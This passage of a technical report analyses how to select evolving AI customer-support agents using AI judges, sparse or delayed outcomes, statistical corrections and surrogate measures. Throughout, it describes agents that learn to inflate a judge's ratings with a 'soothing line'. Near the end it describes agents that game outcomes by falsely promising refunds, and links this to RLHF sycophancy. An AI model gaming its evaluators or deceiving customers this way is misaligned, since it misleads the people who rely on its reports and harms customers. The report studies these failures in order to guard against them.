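On a second function, measuring the best candidates needed six true evaluations per generation, or five with retraining. With retraining, two were enough for the search to report the correct value of its best design, but that design was still far from the optimum. Collecting more data in advance helped only on small problems. Adding 150 random points removed the false optima from functions of two variables, but 450 points did not remove them with 12 variables.

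The fraction of one half may not carry over to the shop. The engineers' true evaluations were exact, whereas one customer's behaviour is weak evidence about an agent. But an AI judge has general knowledge that a small network trained on about 1,000 points lacks. The advantages of measuring the leading candidates and feeding the results back into the model are more likely to carry over.

### The prediction-powered correction

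Evolution control replaces some scores with true ones. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced, also uses the measured cases to correct the average score of the rest:

corrected score = mean J over all cases + mean (O − J) over the measured cases

Suppose one agent handles 1,000 conversations and the judge passes 900 of them. The shop picks 100 at random and finds out whether each customer's problem was really solved. The judge had passed 88 of these, but 18 of those problems were unsolved. It had failed the other 12, of which two were solved. The mean of O − J is (2 − 18) / 100 = −0.16, so the corrected success rate is 0.90 − 0.16 = 0.74.

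The outcomes alone give 0.72. The corrected figure is slightly higher because the judge passed 88% of the checked conversations but 90% of all conversations, which suggests the shop happened to draw a slightly difficult sample.

With random picks, the correction is right on average however bad the judge is, because the expected value of J plus the expected value of O − J is the expected value of O. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for samples of any size. The judge's quality affects only the precision. With *N* cases in total and *n* measured ones, the variances are

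corrected score: var(O) / *N* + (1/*n* − 1/*N*) × var(O − J)

outcomes alone: var(O) / *N* + (1/*n* − 1/*N*) × var(O)

The first term is the luck that would remain if the shop measured every conversation, and the second comes from measuring only *n* of them. The correction therefore lowers the variance exactly when O − J varies less than O does. Here are three judges on the same 100 checks, with 72 solved problems each time:

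| Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Standard error | Checks needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3.0 points | 222 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.2 points | 114 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.3 points | 72 |

The estimate from outcomes alone has a standard error of 4.5 points, so using the third judge makes the estimate worse. The shop can fix this by multiplying J by a constant before applying the formula. The best constant is cov(O, J) / var(J), which is 0.2 for the third judge and lowers the standard error of the estimate to 4.4 points.

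A corrected score works like an outcome measure with less noise, and it contains no B. In the earlier example with 25 outcomes per agent, the best weighted sum raised V by 0.99 and B by 0.49 in one generation. If a judge as good as the first one makes each outcome as informative as 2.2 outcomes without a judge, selection on the corrected score alone raises V by about 1.02 and leaves B unchanged on average. With one outcome per agent, the same method raises V by only 0.29 because the correction for each agent is mostly noise.

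### How much a judge can contribute

The benefit depends on whether the judge can tell good work from bad. *Competence, Not Accuracy* models a judge without an answer key as a hidden solver that works out its own answer and approves the candidate's if the two match. The judges that commit to an answer first do this openly. Let *c* be the judge's competence, meaning its chance of reaching the right answer, and *k* the number of possible answers.

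If the candidate is right, the judge approves with probability *c*. If the candidate is wrong, the judge approves only if it is also wrong and has picked the same one of the *k* − 1 wrong answers, which has probability (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1). The AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, counting ties as half. For a yes-or-no judge it equals half of 1 plus the first probability minus the second, which gives

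AUC = 1/2 + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1))

A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions has an AUC of 0.73. At 25%, the rate of guessing, the AUC is 0.5 and the ratings carry no information.

The formula assumes that the judge and the candidate make their mistakes independently. If the judge approves a share ρ of wrong answers, the AUC is (1 + *c* − ρ) / 2. Models trained on similar data often choose the same wrong option. If that raises ρ from 0.13 to 0.5 in the example, the AUC drops to 0.55. Once ρ exceeds *c*, the judge approves wrong answers more often than right ones, so competence above 1/*k* is necessary but not sufficient.

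The experiments used Claude Sonnet to judge answers from the smaller Claude Haiku. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet solved 27% of the problems itself. At that accuracy, the formula gives an AUC of at most 0.54, and the measured AUC was 0.49. On factual questions, the AUC first appeared to be 0.86 but fell to 0.74 when the researchers compared only answers to the same question. A judge can get a higher AUC just by giving higher ratings on easy questions, which doesn't help to choose between agents that face the same customers.

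Published accuracy is a poor guide to competence. Sonnet scored 84% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the researchers left out those it failed to finish, and 63% when they counted those as unsolved. It scored 55% on similar but less widely circulated questions.

The team then used different signals to choose which changes to an agent's written instructions to keep. A judge passed the screen if its AUC was reliably above 0.5.

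| Task and deciding signal | Final score | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: true score | 0.908 | 0% | 0% |
| Facts: judge that passed the screen | 0.825 | 0% | 44% |
| Facts: judge that failed the screen | 0.842 | 33% | 33% |
| Facts: random decisions | 0.875 | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics: true score | 0.363 | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics: judge that failed the screen | 0.238 | 50% | 50% |
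| Mathematics: random decisions | 0.350 | 25% | 25% |

The judge that passed the screen accepted no harmful changes, but it rejected so many good ones that the final score was no better than with random decisions. These results are weak grounds for predicting final performance, because there were only three runs per signal on facts and two on mathematics. Like commit-first judging, the screen applies only to questions with a single right answer.

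### One correction for many agents

Subtracting a single estimate of the judge's average error from every rating has no effect on selection, because all the ratings shift by the same amount. Agents with the soothing line would keep their full advantage. Separate corrections for each agent could reduce that advantage, but they require outcomes for all 20 agents.

Lee and colleagues use a slightly richer correction based on two error rates, and show that it can be more precise than human labels alone for some combinations of those rates. Let *s* be the share of good conversations the judge passes and *t* the share of bad ones it fails. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive what happens when rates *s*₀ and *t*₀ from a calibration set are applied to an agent with true success rate θ and different rates *s* and *t*:

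bias = [θ(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − θ)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1)

Suppose the judge normally passes 95% of good conversations and fails 70% of bad ones, but fails only 50% of bad ones when the agent sounds soothing. If scores are corrected using the normal rates, a soothing agent that solves 70% of problems gets a corrected score of 79% and ranks above a plain-spoken agent that solves 75%.

Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents that found differences of this size. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In Ameur and colleagues' own partly simulated test with four agents, the two-rate correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions, even with the exact rates for the calibration set. Random checks of each agent kept the bias below 0.003.

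A correction can also depend on features of the work, such as its length. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a student who tests whether a plain-writing mode improves answers. The judge's scores show no difference across 60 items, but its length bias affects answers written with and without the mode differently. After correcting for this bias with human labels, the student finds that the mode helps.

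Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, learn a curve that converts ratings into expected outcomes, with response length as an optional second input. They tested it on five versions of a chatbot and about 5,000 prompts. With outcome labels for 5% of the cases, it put 99% of pairs in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Because GPT-5 supplied the labels, the 99% measures agreement with a stronger AI judge rather than with real-world outcomes. For one deliberately unhelpful version, the converted ratings were 0.31 too high. The method checks for such errors using a small labelled sample from each new version, and this check flagged the unhelpful one.

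Correcting the judge for each added feature requires more labels. Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 groups by length, task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the attempts to be scored fell into groups with enough labels for a correction, and even with 4,800 labels, only 80% did. More labels can't correct for a feature that nobody thought to record, such as a soothing line.

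### Which agents and conversations to measure

Picking agents to measure at random keeps the correction unbiased but can miss a rare exploit. If one agent in 1,000 has found a trick worth 10 rating points, measuring 20 random agents finds it 2% of the time, while measuring the 20 highest-rated agents finds it almost every time. *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin and Rasheed, 2005) also lists measuring the candidates with the most uncertain scores or one representative from each cluster of similar candidates.

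If the shop measures only the top scorers and leaves the other ratings unchanged, worse agents can overtake them. In the first example of selection by a judge alone, the top fifth have an average rating of 2.42 and an average true value of 0.81. Accurate measurement would cut their average score to 0.81. Unmeasured agents just below the cut-off would keep ratings of about 1.46 and rank above them, although their true value averages only 0.49. The shop therefore has to correct the unmeasured ratings too, in this example by dividing them by three. To learn that correction, it needs outcomes from agents across the whole range of ratings.

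The same caution applies to checking one agent's conversations. Suppose the judge passes 880 of 1,000 conversations and fails 120, and that 700 of the passes and 20 of the failures really went well. The shop checks all 120 failures and a random tenth of the passes. On average, 90 of the 208 checked conversations went well, or 43%, although the true rate is 72%. Dividing each checked result by its probability of being checked corrects this. Each checked pass then counts ten times, which gives (20 + 70 × 10) / 1,000 = 72%.

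Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that without this reweighting the estimate can stay wrong however many checks the shop makes. They also prove that ratings alone cannot guarantee the right choice, since two situations can produce identical ratings but have different best agents. Their method gives every conversation, even one that looks easy, a minimum chance of being checked. That minimum shouldn't be tiny, because a conversation with a 1% chance of being checked counts a hundred times if it is picked. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if the chance of collecting human feedback on a pair of models falls towards zero, estimates of which one people prefer no longer improve at the usual rate.

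Randomisation also protects against judges that share mistakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated judges that overrated everything, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The confidence intervals stayed valid each time because their validity depends on the random checks rather than on the judges' accuracy.

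If the aim is only to find the best agent, many checks are unnecessary. Ao and colleagues compared four set-ups that sort bank customers' queries by topic. All four gave the same answer on 338 of 385 queries, so the correct labels for those queries could not affect the comparison. Finding a set-up within one percentage point of the best took 222 labels when queries were picked at random from the full set, 28 when they were picked at random from the 47 on which the set-ups disagreed, and 24 with a more adaptive rule.

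This saving requires a label that can grade all four answers, but a refund that arrives shows only what one agent did. In another experiment, Ao and colleagues used a method for checks that grade one output at a time, and none of 1,000 runs had reached a decision after 2,000 rounds. The agents' past results may be an easier source of savings. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) predicts missing benchmark scores from patterns across 2,200 models, applies an unbiased correction, and finds the best model with up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard method.

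### Evolving the judge and freezing it

Outcome data can also be used to build a better judge. Wahi's attempts to do this by revising a marking scheme brought no lasting gain. In *JET*, Teng, Cai and An (2026) instead evolve the judge's whole program, which extracts evidence from a record of the agent's actions, calls a language model and adjusts the resulting score.

Their main test was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The judge evolved for 20 rounds on 500 attempts to buy clothing, with known rewards, and a further 300 attempts decided which version to keep. Teng and colleagues then froze it and let it guide 40 rounds of evolution on agent programs that bought other goods. They looked at the true rewards only afterwards. The table shows results on 500 new tasks, averaged over five runs that started from an unevolved program:

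| Source of the selection signal | Average reward | Fully correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| The model that writes the programs | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed marking scheme | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Evolved judge | 0.792 | 50.6% |

The evolved judge led the search to produce better programs, probably because it gave fairer credit for partly correct purchases and more useful comments. Better choices among finished programs explain little of the gap between the two judges. On the tasks used during evolution, perfect final selection would have closed only about a tenth of it.

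The size of the gain is uncertain. In Teng and colleagues' first series, the evolved judge reached an average reward of 0.780 on the tasks used during evolution, compared with 0.697 for the fixed scheme. In a second series with the same tasks and search settings, the evolved judge reached 0.698. A judge with only its prompt optimised reached 0.551 in that series, so evolving the code as well seems worthwhile.

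A frozen judge keeps its remaining errors while the agents change. On purchases that earned no reward, the evolved judge gave average scores of 0.30 and 0.40 in two sets of attempts, compared with 0.15 from the fixed scheme. This did little harm because total failures made up only 3% to 4% of attempts. But if a program turned difficult partial successes into total failures, its score would fall by less than it should, and the frozen judge could not correct the error.

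There is slight evidence that agents had begun to adapt to the judge. The judge's average error was 0.117 on new clothing tasks, 0.168 on programs that evolved under the fixed scheme, and 0.184 on programs that evolved under the judge's guidance. But its average score for the selected programs was 0.749, below their true reward of 0.780, so they had not learned to inflate it within 40 rounds. Teng and colleagues did not test outcomes that, like the arrival of a refund from the shop, depend on information the judge can't observe.

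### Why a correction expires

A correction applies to the population it was estimated from, and selection changes that population. When 1% of agents use the soothing line, it raises the average rating by 0.001, and 100 random checks have a 37% chance of including no agent that uses it. Ten generations later, 60% of agents use the line and the average error is 0.06. The first sample might have given no warning of this error, even if it was perfectly accurate.

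Selection also weakens the relation between ratings and true value, so the weights in a combined score go out of date. In the example where dividing by three was right, an extra rating point is worth a third of a point of true value before selection and about a quarter of a point after one round, if the agents only copy themselves. Ameur and colleagues accordingly limit their running guarantee to a frozen agent on independently drawn tasks, and the guarantee no longer holds once the agent is updated.

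The shop therefore has to keep measuring. Jin reports that checking at a fixed frequency can make the search swing back and forth, because the approximate model's accuracy changes along the way. A method from Honda Research Institute Europe adjusts the frequency instead. After each cycle of generations, it compares the model's scores with the new true evaluations, retrains the model, and schedules more true evaluations for the next cycle if the error was large. It normally keeps at least one fully evaluated generation per cycle so it can estimate the error.

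That estimate is unreliable when outcomes are noisy. For the judge with 18 wrong passes and two wrong fails, O − J has a standard deviation of about 0.42. A standard test would need about 15 random checks for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.31, as with Landesberg and Narayan's unhelpful chatbot. Detecting the soothing line's shift of 0.06 with the same probability would take about 380. The shop could pool checks over several generations to reach 380, but the soothing line would keep spreading in the meantime.

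## Sparse, late and noisy outcomes

The judge's errors can still affect selection even when candidates have no way to exploit the outcome measure. With few observations per agent, luck determines which agents have the best outcomes, and the best weight for outcomes is so low that selection depends mostly on the judge's ratings. When outcomes are missing or late, selection may depend entirely on those ratings.

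### How many customers a comparison takes

Suppose the shop measures the percentage of customers who buy something within a week of talking to an agent, and the true rate is 5% for one agent and 5.5% for another. Each customer either buys or doesn't, so the rate observed over *n* customers has variance *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*, where *p* is the true rate. The variance of the difference between two agents' observed rates is the sum of their variances.

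A test at the usual 5% significance level accepts a difference if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting it equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here that is 7.85 × 0.0995 / 0.000025, or about 31,000 customers per agent. A population of 20 agents would need some 620,000 customers in every generation. The number depends mostly on the size of the difference:

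| Success rates compared | Customers needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 5% and 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 5% and 5.25% | 122,000 |

Large companies can collect such samples, but may use them only for a final test. *SPAR* (2026) describes AI sales agents that develop their strategies in simulation, without feedback from live customers. The researchers then tested the agents on the wholesale marketplace 1688, assigning over 30,000 merchants to each group and counting transactions within seven days of the last contact. SPAR's conversion rate was 15.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of a simply prompted agent.

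Mature products need even more data because the remaining gains are small. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), AI agents propose changes to YouTube's recommender, and one change to its training method raised a site-wide metric by 0.06%. Detecting a relative change of that size in a 5% conversion rate would take over 800 million users per group.

Selection can make progress with much weaker evidence. With 2,000 customers each, the 5.5% agent finishes ahead of the 5% agent about three times in four, so over many such comparisons the better agents leave more offspring. However, improvement is slower, and the leading agent can't be assumed to be the best.

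### The luckiest of many candidates

If 100 agents all have a true rate of 5% and each gets 1,000 customers, their observed rates will have a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest observed rate will be about 5 + 2.51 × 0.69 = 6.7%. This is about a third higher than the true rate, and the difference is entirely due to chance.

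| Number of equal agents | Best observed rate, 1,000 customers each | Best observed rate, 10,000 customers each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 5.5% |

Offspring do not inherit luck, so the leader's children go back to 5%, but the shop's records of its own progress become too optimistic.

Agents with little data are also more likely to score well above their true rate by luck. An agent with a true rate of 5% will show 6% or more about a quarter of the time if it has had 250 customers, and well under 1% of the time if it has had 4,000. A rule that keeps the top fraction will therefore keep many agents that the shop has barely tested. Ackley, in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, proves a general version of this for very large populations. Copying candidates in proportion to their scores favours the highest average score, whereas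 keeping a top fraction favours candidates that sometimes score very high, so a candidate can win because its scores vary more.

### Shrinkage towards the mean

Shrinkage corrects an observed rate by moving it towards the average of all agents, and moves it further when there is less data behind it:

estimate = average + *n* / (*n* + *k*) × (observed rate − average)

The constant *k* is the variance of a single customer's result divided by the variance of the agents' true rates. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, *k* is 0.0475 / 0.000025 = 1,900. The formula gives the same answer as adding 1,900 imaginary customers who buy at the average rate.

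For the leader with 1,000 customers and an observed 6.7%, the factor is 1,000 / 2,900 = 0.345. The estimate is 5 + 0.345 × 1.7, or about 5.6%, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent lead was luck.

If every agent has the same number of customers, shrinkage makes the reported rates more believable but doesn't change the ranking. It can change which agents are selected when the numbers differ. An agent with nine sales from 100 customers has an observed rate of 9% but an estimated rate of 5.2%. An agent with 300 sales from 5,000 customers has an observed rate of 6% but an estimated rate of 5.7%, so it ranks higher after shrinkage.

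Shrinkage can cause selection to miss rare discoveries. If a new edit really produces a 9% agent, its first 100 customers will barely change its estimate, and selection may discard it before more arrive. The shop also needs a value for *k*, which it can estimate only roughly from 20 agents.

### Fresh data for the winners

The more direct remedy is to test the selected agent again on new customers. The first result is biased because the shop used it to choose the agent. The second result played no part in that choice, so it is right on average.

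*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection scores overstate accuracy in systems that rewrite their own instructions. The tasks had exact answers, so each item was scored correctly and the selection score's only fault was that it covered few items. In each generation, a model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. The loop used the same items for selection in every generation, and 600 others served as a held-out check. The final selection score overstated held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

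They found the same problem in GEPA, the prompt-evolution system that samples parents from a Pareto front. With 16 validation items, its apparent and real gains were as follows:

| Task and starting point | Gain on validation items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, simple prompt | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank queries, simple prompt | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
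| School maths, simple prompt | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Sorting questions by type, already evolved prompt | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Sorting bank queries, already evolved prompt | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |

The last two rows are probably closest to a long evolutionary run, where most of the easy improvements have already been found. In Hu and Tang's own loops, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation were improvements. This bias affects the scores GEPA selects on, but not its published results, which come from separate test sets.

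Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This required a tenth as much evaluation as scoring the candidates in the loop. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that reliably detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

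Reporting scores honestly did not by itself produce better prompts. One of their acceptance rules chose the best rewrite on half the items and required it to win again on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule scored 1.6 points lower than the simple rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger selection sets improved the final prompts on one task but not on another. For GEPA, larger sets made no clear difference, partly because scoring each candidate on 256 items left budget for far fewer candidates.

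Hu and Tang also describe a possible side effect of reusing items, which they call lock-in. If the current instructions won partly by luck on those items, a challenger has to beat a score inflated by that luck. This blocks some harmful changes and some good ones, and the experiments don't show which effect matters more.

### Evolution on live web traffic

*Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) gives the most complete account of evolution on real outcomes. It describes Ascend, a commercial system that evolves web pages to raise the share of visitors who buy or register. Ascend uses no AI judge, so its outcome weight, in this report's terms, is 1.

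A designer lists the elements of a page that may change and the possible values of each. Each design in the first generation is the existing page with one element changed, so few visitors see a very bad design. The system shows each design to about 2,000 visitors, keeps the better half of the combined old and new designs, and recombines the elements of the successful ones. It continues to show the surviving designs to new visitors, so the estimates for the leading designs become more precise.

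The main case study varied nine elements of a site for online education programmes, which gave 381,024 possible combinations. Evolution ran for four generations over 60 days and tested 111 designs on 599,008 visitor interactions. The existing page converted 5.61% of visitors and the best evolved design 8.22%, an improvement of 46.6%. In a separate test on about 6,500 new interactions, the improvement was 43.5%. That test was too small to show whether the 46.6% was inflated, because its standard error on the improvement was more than 10 percentage points, but it does rule out luck as the main explanation for the improvement.

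The run succeeded with 2,000 visitors per design because large improvements were available. By the formula above, telling 5.61% from 8.22% takes about 1,500 visitors per design. If the best possible gain had been half a percentage point, the run's 599,008 interactions would have been enough to test only 17 designs properly. The method is also hard to copy without heavy traffic, since a company with 2,000 support conversations a month would need 25 years to collect that many interactions.

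In *Ascend by Evolv*, Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues list eleven further applications, with tests of three to 12 weeks and gains from 9% to 434%. These are the vendor's own figures, and the article describes a re-test on fresh visitors only for the education site. During a run, the leading design's estimated rate jumped at the start of each generation because some new designs had been lucky with their first few visitors, and it fell back as more visitors arrived.

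The system uses a form of shrinkage to calculate the probability that a design beats the existing page. It starts from the average rate of all designs tested so far or, better, from the rates of the design's parents, since a design inherits most of its elements from them.

Choosing the final winner needs more care because the design with the best record has probably been lucky. *How to select a winner in evolutionary optimization?* (Miikkulainen, Shahrzad and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that scores each design by the average result of similar designs. This reduces the effect of luck in one design's traffic, but it also reduces the effect of any real advantage that design has over similar designs.

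Qiu and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, instead use bandit algorithms to send more visitors to promising designs as results come in. One of these algorithms, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible conversion rate for each design based on its results so far, and shows the next visitor the design with the highest draw. Another, successive rejects, repeatedly drops the design with the lowest observed conversion rate and divides the remaining traffic among the rest.

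They tested these methods on simulated visitors, with 20 designs and 10,000 visits per generation, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The average possible design converted at 5.0% and the best at 8.5%. Thompson sampling and successive rejects found better designs than an even split of visits and lost fewer sales during the test. A third algorithm, UCB1, did no better than an even split. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each observed rate, and after 500 visits to each design that bonus is about 19 percentage points, far more than any real difference between designs.

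Qiu and Miikkulainen also tried holding back some traffic for a final comparison of the best designs from all generations. After ten generations, this used the same traffic as an ordinary run with 11,000 visits per generation, and after 15 it used slightly less. The winners were reliably better than the ordinary run's, and also better than those from averaging over neighbours. For the support agents, this suggests saving perhaps a tenth of the outcome data to re-test the leaders. However, the simulation had stable conversion rates and instant results, whereas real customers' behaviour changes and their outcomes take time to arrive.

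### Ratings averaged over many outputs

A shop without that much traffic will want to rely on the judge, which can rate every conversation. The full results of Mishler's tests, which correlate ratings with true scores on five tasks, support this up to a point:

| Task | Correlation for single attempts | Correlation for agent averages | Better of two agents chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 0.81 | 0.97 | 97% |
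| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Extracting names from text | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Extracting terms from contracts | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

Mishler published these figures on the site of TensorZero, which makes tools for developing AI agents and so has an interest in the conclusion. The conditions were also favourable. A language model with access to training data wrote the evaluators and was told to match the true metric as closely as possible. The agents differed in their underlying models as well as their prompts, which probably made them easier to tell apart than 20 siblings with slightly different instructions.

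On the last two tasks, averaging 50 attempts helped much less than on Wordle. Either the agents were nearly equal or the evaluator made the same mistakes across an agent's attempts, and the correlations alone don't show which. As Mishler acknowledges, averaging does not remove a bias that favours one agent's style, such as extra credit for polished work.

### Missing outcomes

Some agents will have no outcome data, perhaps because they are new or because no customer with a refund request has reached them. The shop still needs to score them, and the easiest way is to use the judge's rating alone. An agent that fools the judge then competes on its inflated rating as long as it has no outcome data.

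The running example gives a sense of the damage. V, B and judge noise each have variance 1, and the shop keeps the top fifth. Half the agents, picked at random, have 25 outcomes each, and the shop weights those equally with their ratings. It has four ways to treat the other half:

| Treatment of missing outcomes | Change in V | Change in B | Unmeasured agents among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the rating alone | +0.89 | +0.66 | 56% |
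| Fill in the average outcome | +0.90 | +0.61 | 36% |
| Count as failure | +0.68 | +0.34 | 0% |
| Estimate V from whatever data exist | +0.90 | +0.64 | 44% |

With outcomes for every agent, the changes would be +0.99 and +0.49. In the last row, the shop estimates V as best it can by halving a measured agent's combined score and dividing an unmeasured agent's rating by three. This raises V the most, but only by a small margin. No method of filling in the missing outcomes can recover the information about B that was lost with them.

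Counting missing data as failure limits the judge most, but it reduces the gain in V by about a quarter. It also keeps out every new agent until somebody measures it, so it makes sense only where the shop can measure new agents quickly.

The differences are clearer for a harmful trick. Suppose a line lowers an agent's true success rate by 0.2 but raises its rating by 0.1. With equal weights and β = 5, measured agents with the line leave 0.78 times as many offspring as those without it. If the shop ranks unmeasured agents on ratings alone, those with the line leave 1.65 times as many offspring as those without it, and the line spreads unless the shop measures at least 75% of agents, chosen afresh each generation. Filling in the average outcome instead lowers that threshold to 56%. Counting missing outcomes as failures lowers it to 16%, if success rates and ratings both average 0.75.

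To treat a missing outcome as uncertain, the shop keeps a range of plausible values as well as an estimate, and it can use different ends of the range for different decisions. An agent with a very high upper end is a good one to test next, while an agent with a very low lower end should not have many offspring yet. Thompson sampling automatically favors testing agents that might be very good, because an untested agent's draws vary widely and will sometimes be the highest. A highly rated agent then doesn't stay unmeasured for long, provided that its ratings don't count as outcome data, though some real customers will deal with bad agents during the test.

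All these figures assume that outcomes are missing at random. If an agent's behaviour makes its failures less likely to be recorded, filling in missing outcomes with the average will reward that behaviour.

### Late outcomes

Suppose the shop runs one generation a day and learns after a week whether each refund arrived. Selection then uses only the judge's scores for the first seven generations. At β = 5, the soothing line grows from 1% of agents to 25% in that time, and the first results describe agents from a week ago that may have no copies left in the population.

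Waiting for outcomes before each round of selection removes the problem, but 30 generations would then take seven months instead of one. The shop can also use an agent's late results to evaluate its descendants, because a parent's record is evidence about its offspring for the same reason that it works as a starting point in Ascend. Pooling the outcomes of all agents whose instructions contain a particular line would be better still, because it gives far more data than any single agent has. Even then, a line that was rare a week ago will have few outcomes.

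### Predicting long-run results from early ones

When results take months, the usual remedy is a short-term proxy. The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues combines several early measures into a prediction of the late outcome. To build one, the shop would first use old records to estimate how likely a customer is to be shopping there a year later, given what that customer did in the first week. It would then apply those estimates to the first-week behaviour of each new agent's customers and average the predictions for each agent.

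Suppose old records show that 70% of customers who ordered again within a week were still customers a year later, compared with 40% of the rest. If 10% of one agent's customers order again within a week, the index predicts a one-year retention rate of 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43%. If 14% of another agent's customers order again within a week, it predicts 44.2%.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions the method needs. Which agent a customer gets must be random, at least among otherwise similar customers. The early measures must capture everything about the agent that affects the late result. And the relation between the early measures and the late result must be the same now as in the old records.

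The shop can ensure the first by assigning customers at random, but the second is the weak point. If the 14% agent hands out vouchers that expire in a week, it may only bring forward purchases that customers would have made anyway, and the index will wrongly count these as added loyalty. A customer who was falsely promised a refund may also behave like a satisfied one for the first week.

Hidden differences between customers can also bias the method's estimates. People with more free time may shop more both this week and next year, so estimates from old records can overstate how much an extra order this week improves retention. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this can happen even when the early measures capture the whole effect of a change. At worst, this bias produces the surrogate paradox, in which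 a change improves the early measures but harms the late result.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested such a proxy on Netflix data in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. For 1,098 variants, they compared effects predicted from 14 days of data with effects measured at 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching. High overall agreement is easier to reach if most changes have no clear effect at either date.

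A proxy can also be better than the obvious early measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a field study of customer targeting, found that after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the effect on 18-month revenue. Choosing customers by their raw revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. The exceptions included changes to the quality of content, which is a concern when selecting support agents. For example, Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month,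 but less active after two years.

The experts also warned that a surrogate index looks more certain than it is. In the shop's example, each customer's predicted retention is either 70% or 40%, so it varies much less than the real result, which is either 100% or 0%. The average prediction therefore reaches a given precision with about a thirtieth of the customers that the real results would require. This is very useful if the assumptions hold, but if they fail, the shop gets a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and selection acts on it in every generation.

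Each agent in an evolving population has an early and a late result, so the shop may be able to treat the agents as past experiments and learn which early measures to trust. Simply fitting a line through these results can mislead, because an agent that happened to draw loyal customers will do well on both. The fit can then show a strong relation even if no agent has any effect on loyalty. Sigerson and colleagues mention avoiding this by splitting each agent's customers at random and taking the early result from one half and the late result from the other, so that luck in one half is independent of luck in the other.

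Even a well-fitted index applies only to changes like those it was fitted on, and selection keeps producing new kinds of changes. The workshop's participants agreed that a platform can't validate an index without running at least some long experiments. The shop could keep one early agent in service for a small random share of customers. A year later, it could compare their retention with that of customers served by the evolved agents.

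## When candidates game the outcome measure

When outcomes are few or late, luck affects which agents survive, but it doesn't keep favouring the same agents. A more serious problem arises when agents inherit a habit that improves their records without improving their work. For example, a support agent might falsely promise a refund to a customer, who then leaves a good rating. Let G stand for the part of an outcome score that comes from such habits. The outcome measure is then

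O = V + G + outcome noise

The combined score contains (1 − *w*)B + *w*G, so moving weight from the judge to outcomes makes B grow more slowly and G grow faster. Gaming differs from the corrupted labels in Wahi's field study, where an import error spoiled the records before any agent acted.

### Why evidence from reinforcement learning applies

None of the cases below involved an evolving population. Most come from reinforcement learning or similar training of a single model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why the selection argument still applies. They start from the standard training objective, which favours high-scoring replies and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the exponential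 selection rule, with replies in place of agents. Training therefore changes the average of any trait by

cov(trait, exp(β × reward)) / average of exp(β × reward)

which is the selection term of the Price equation.

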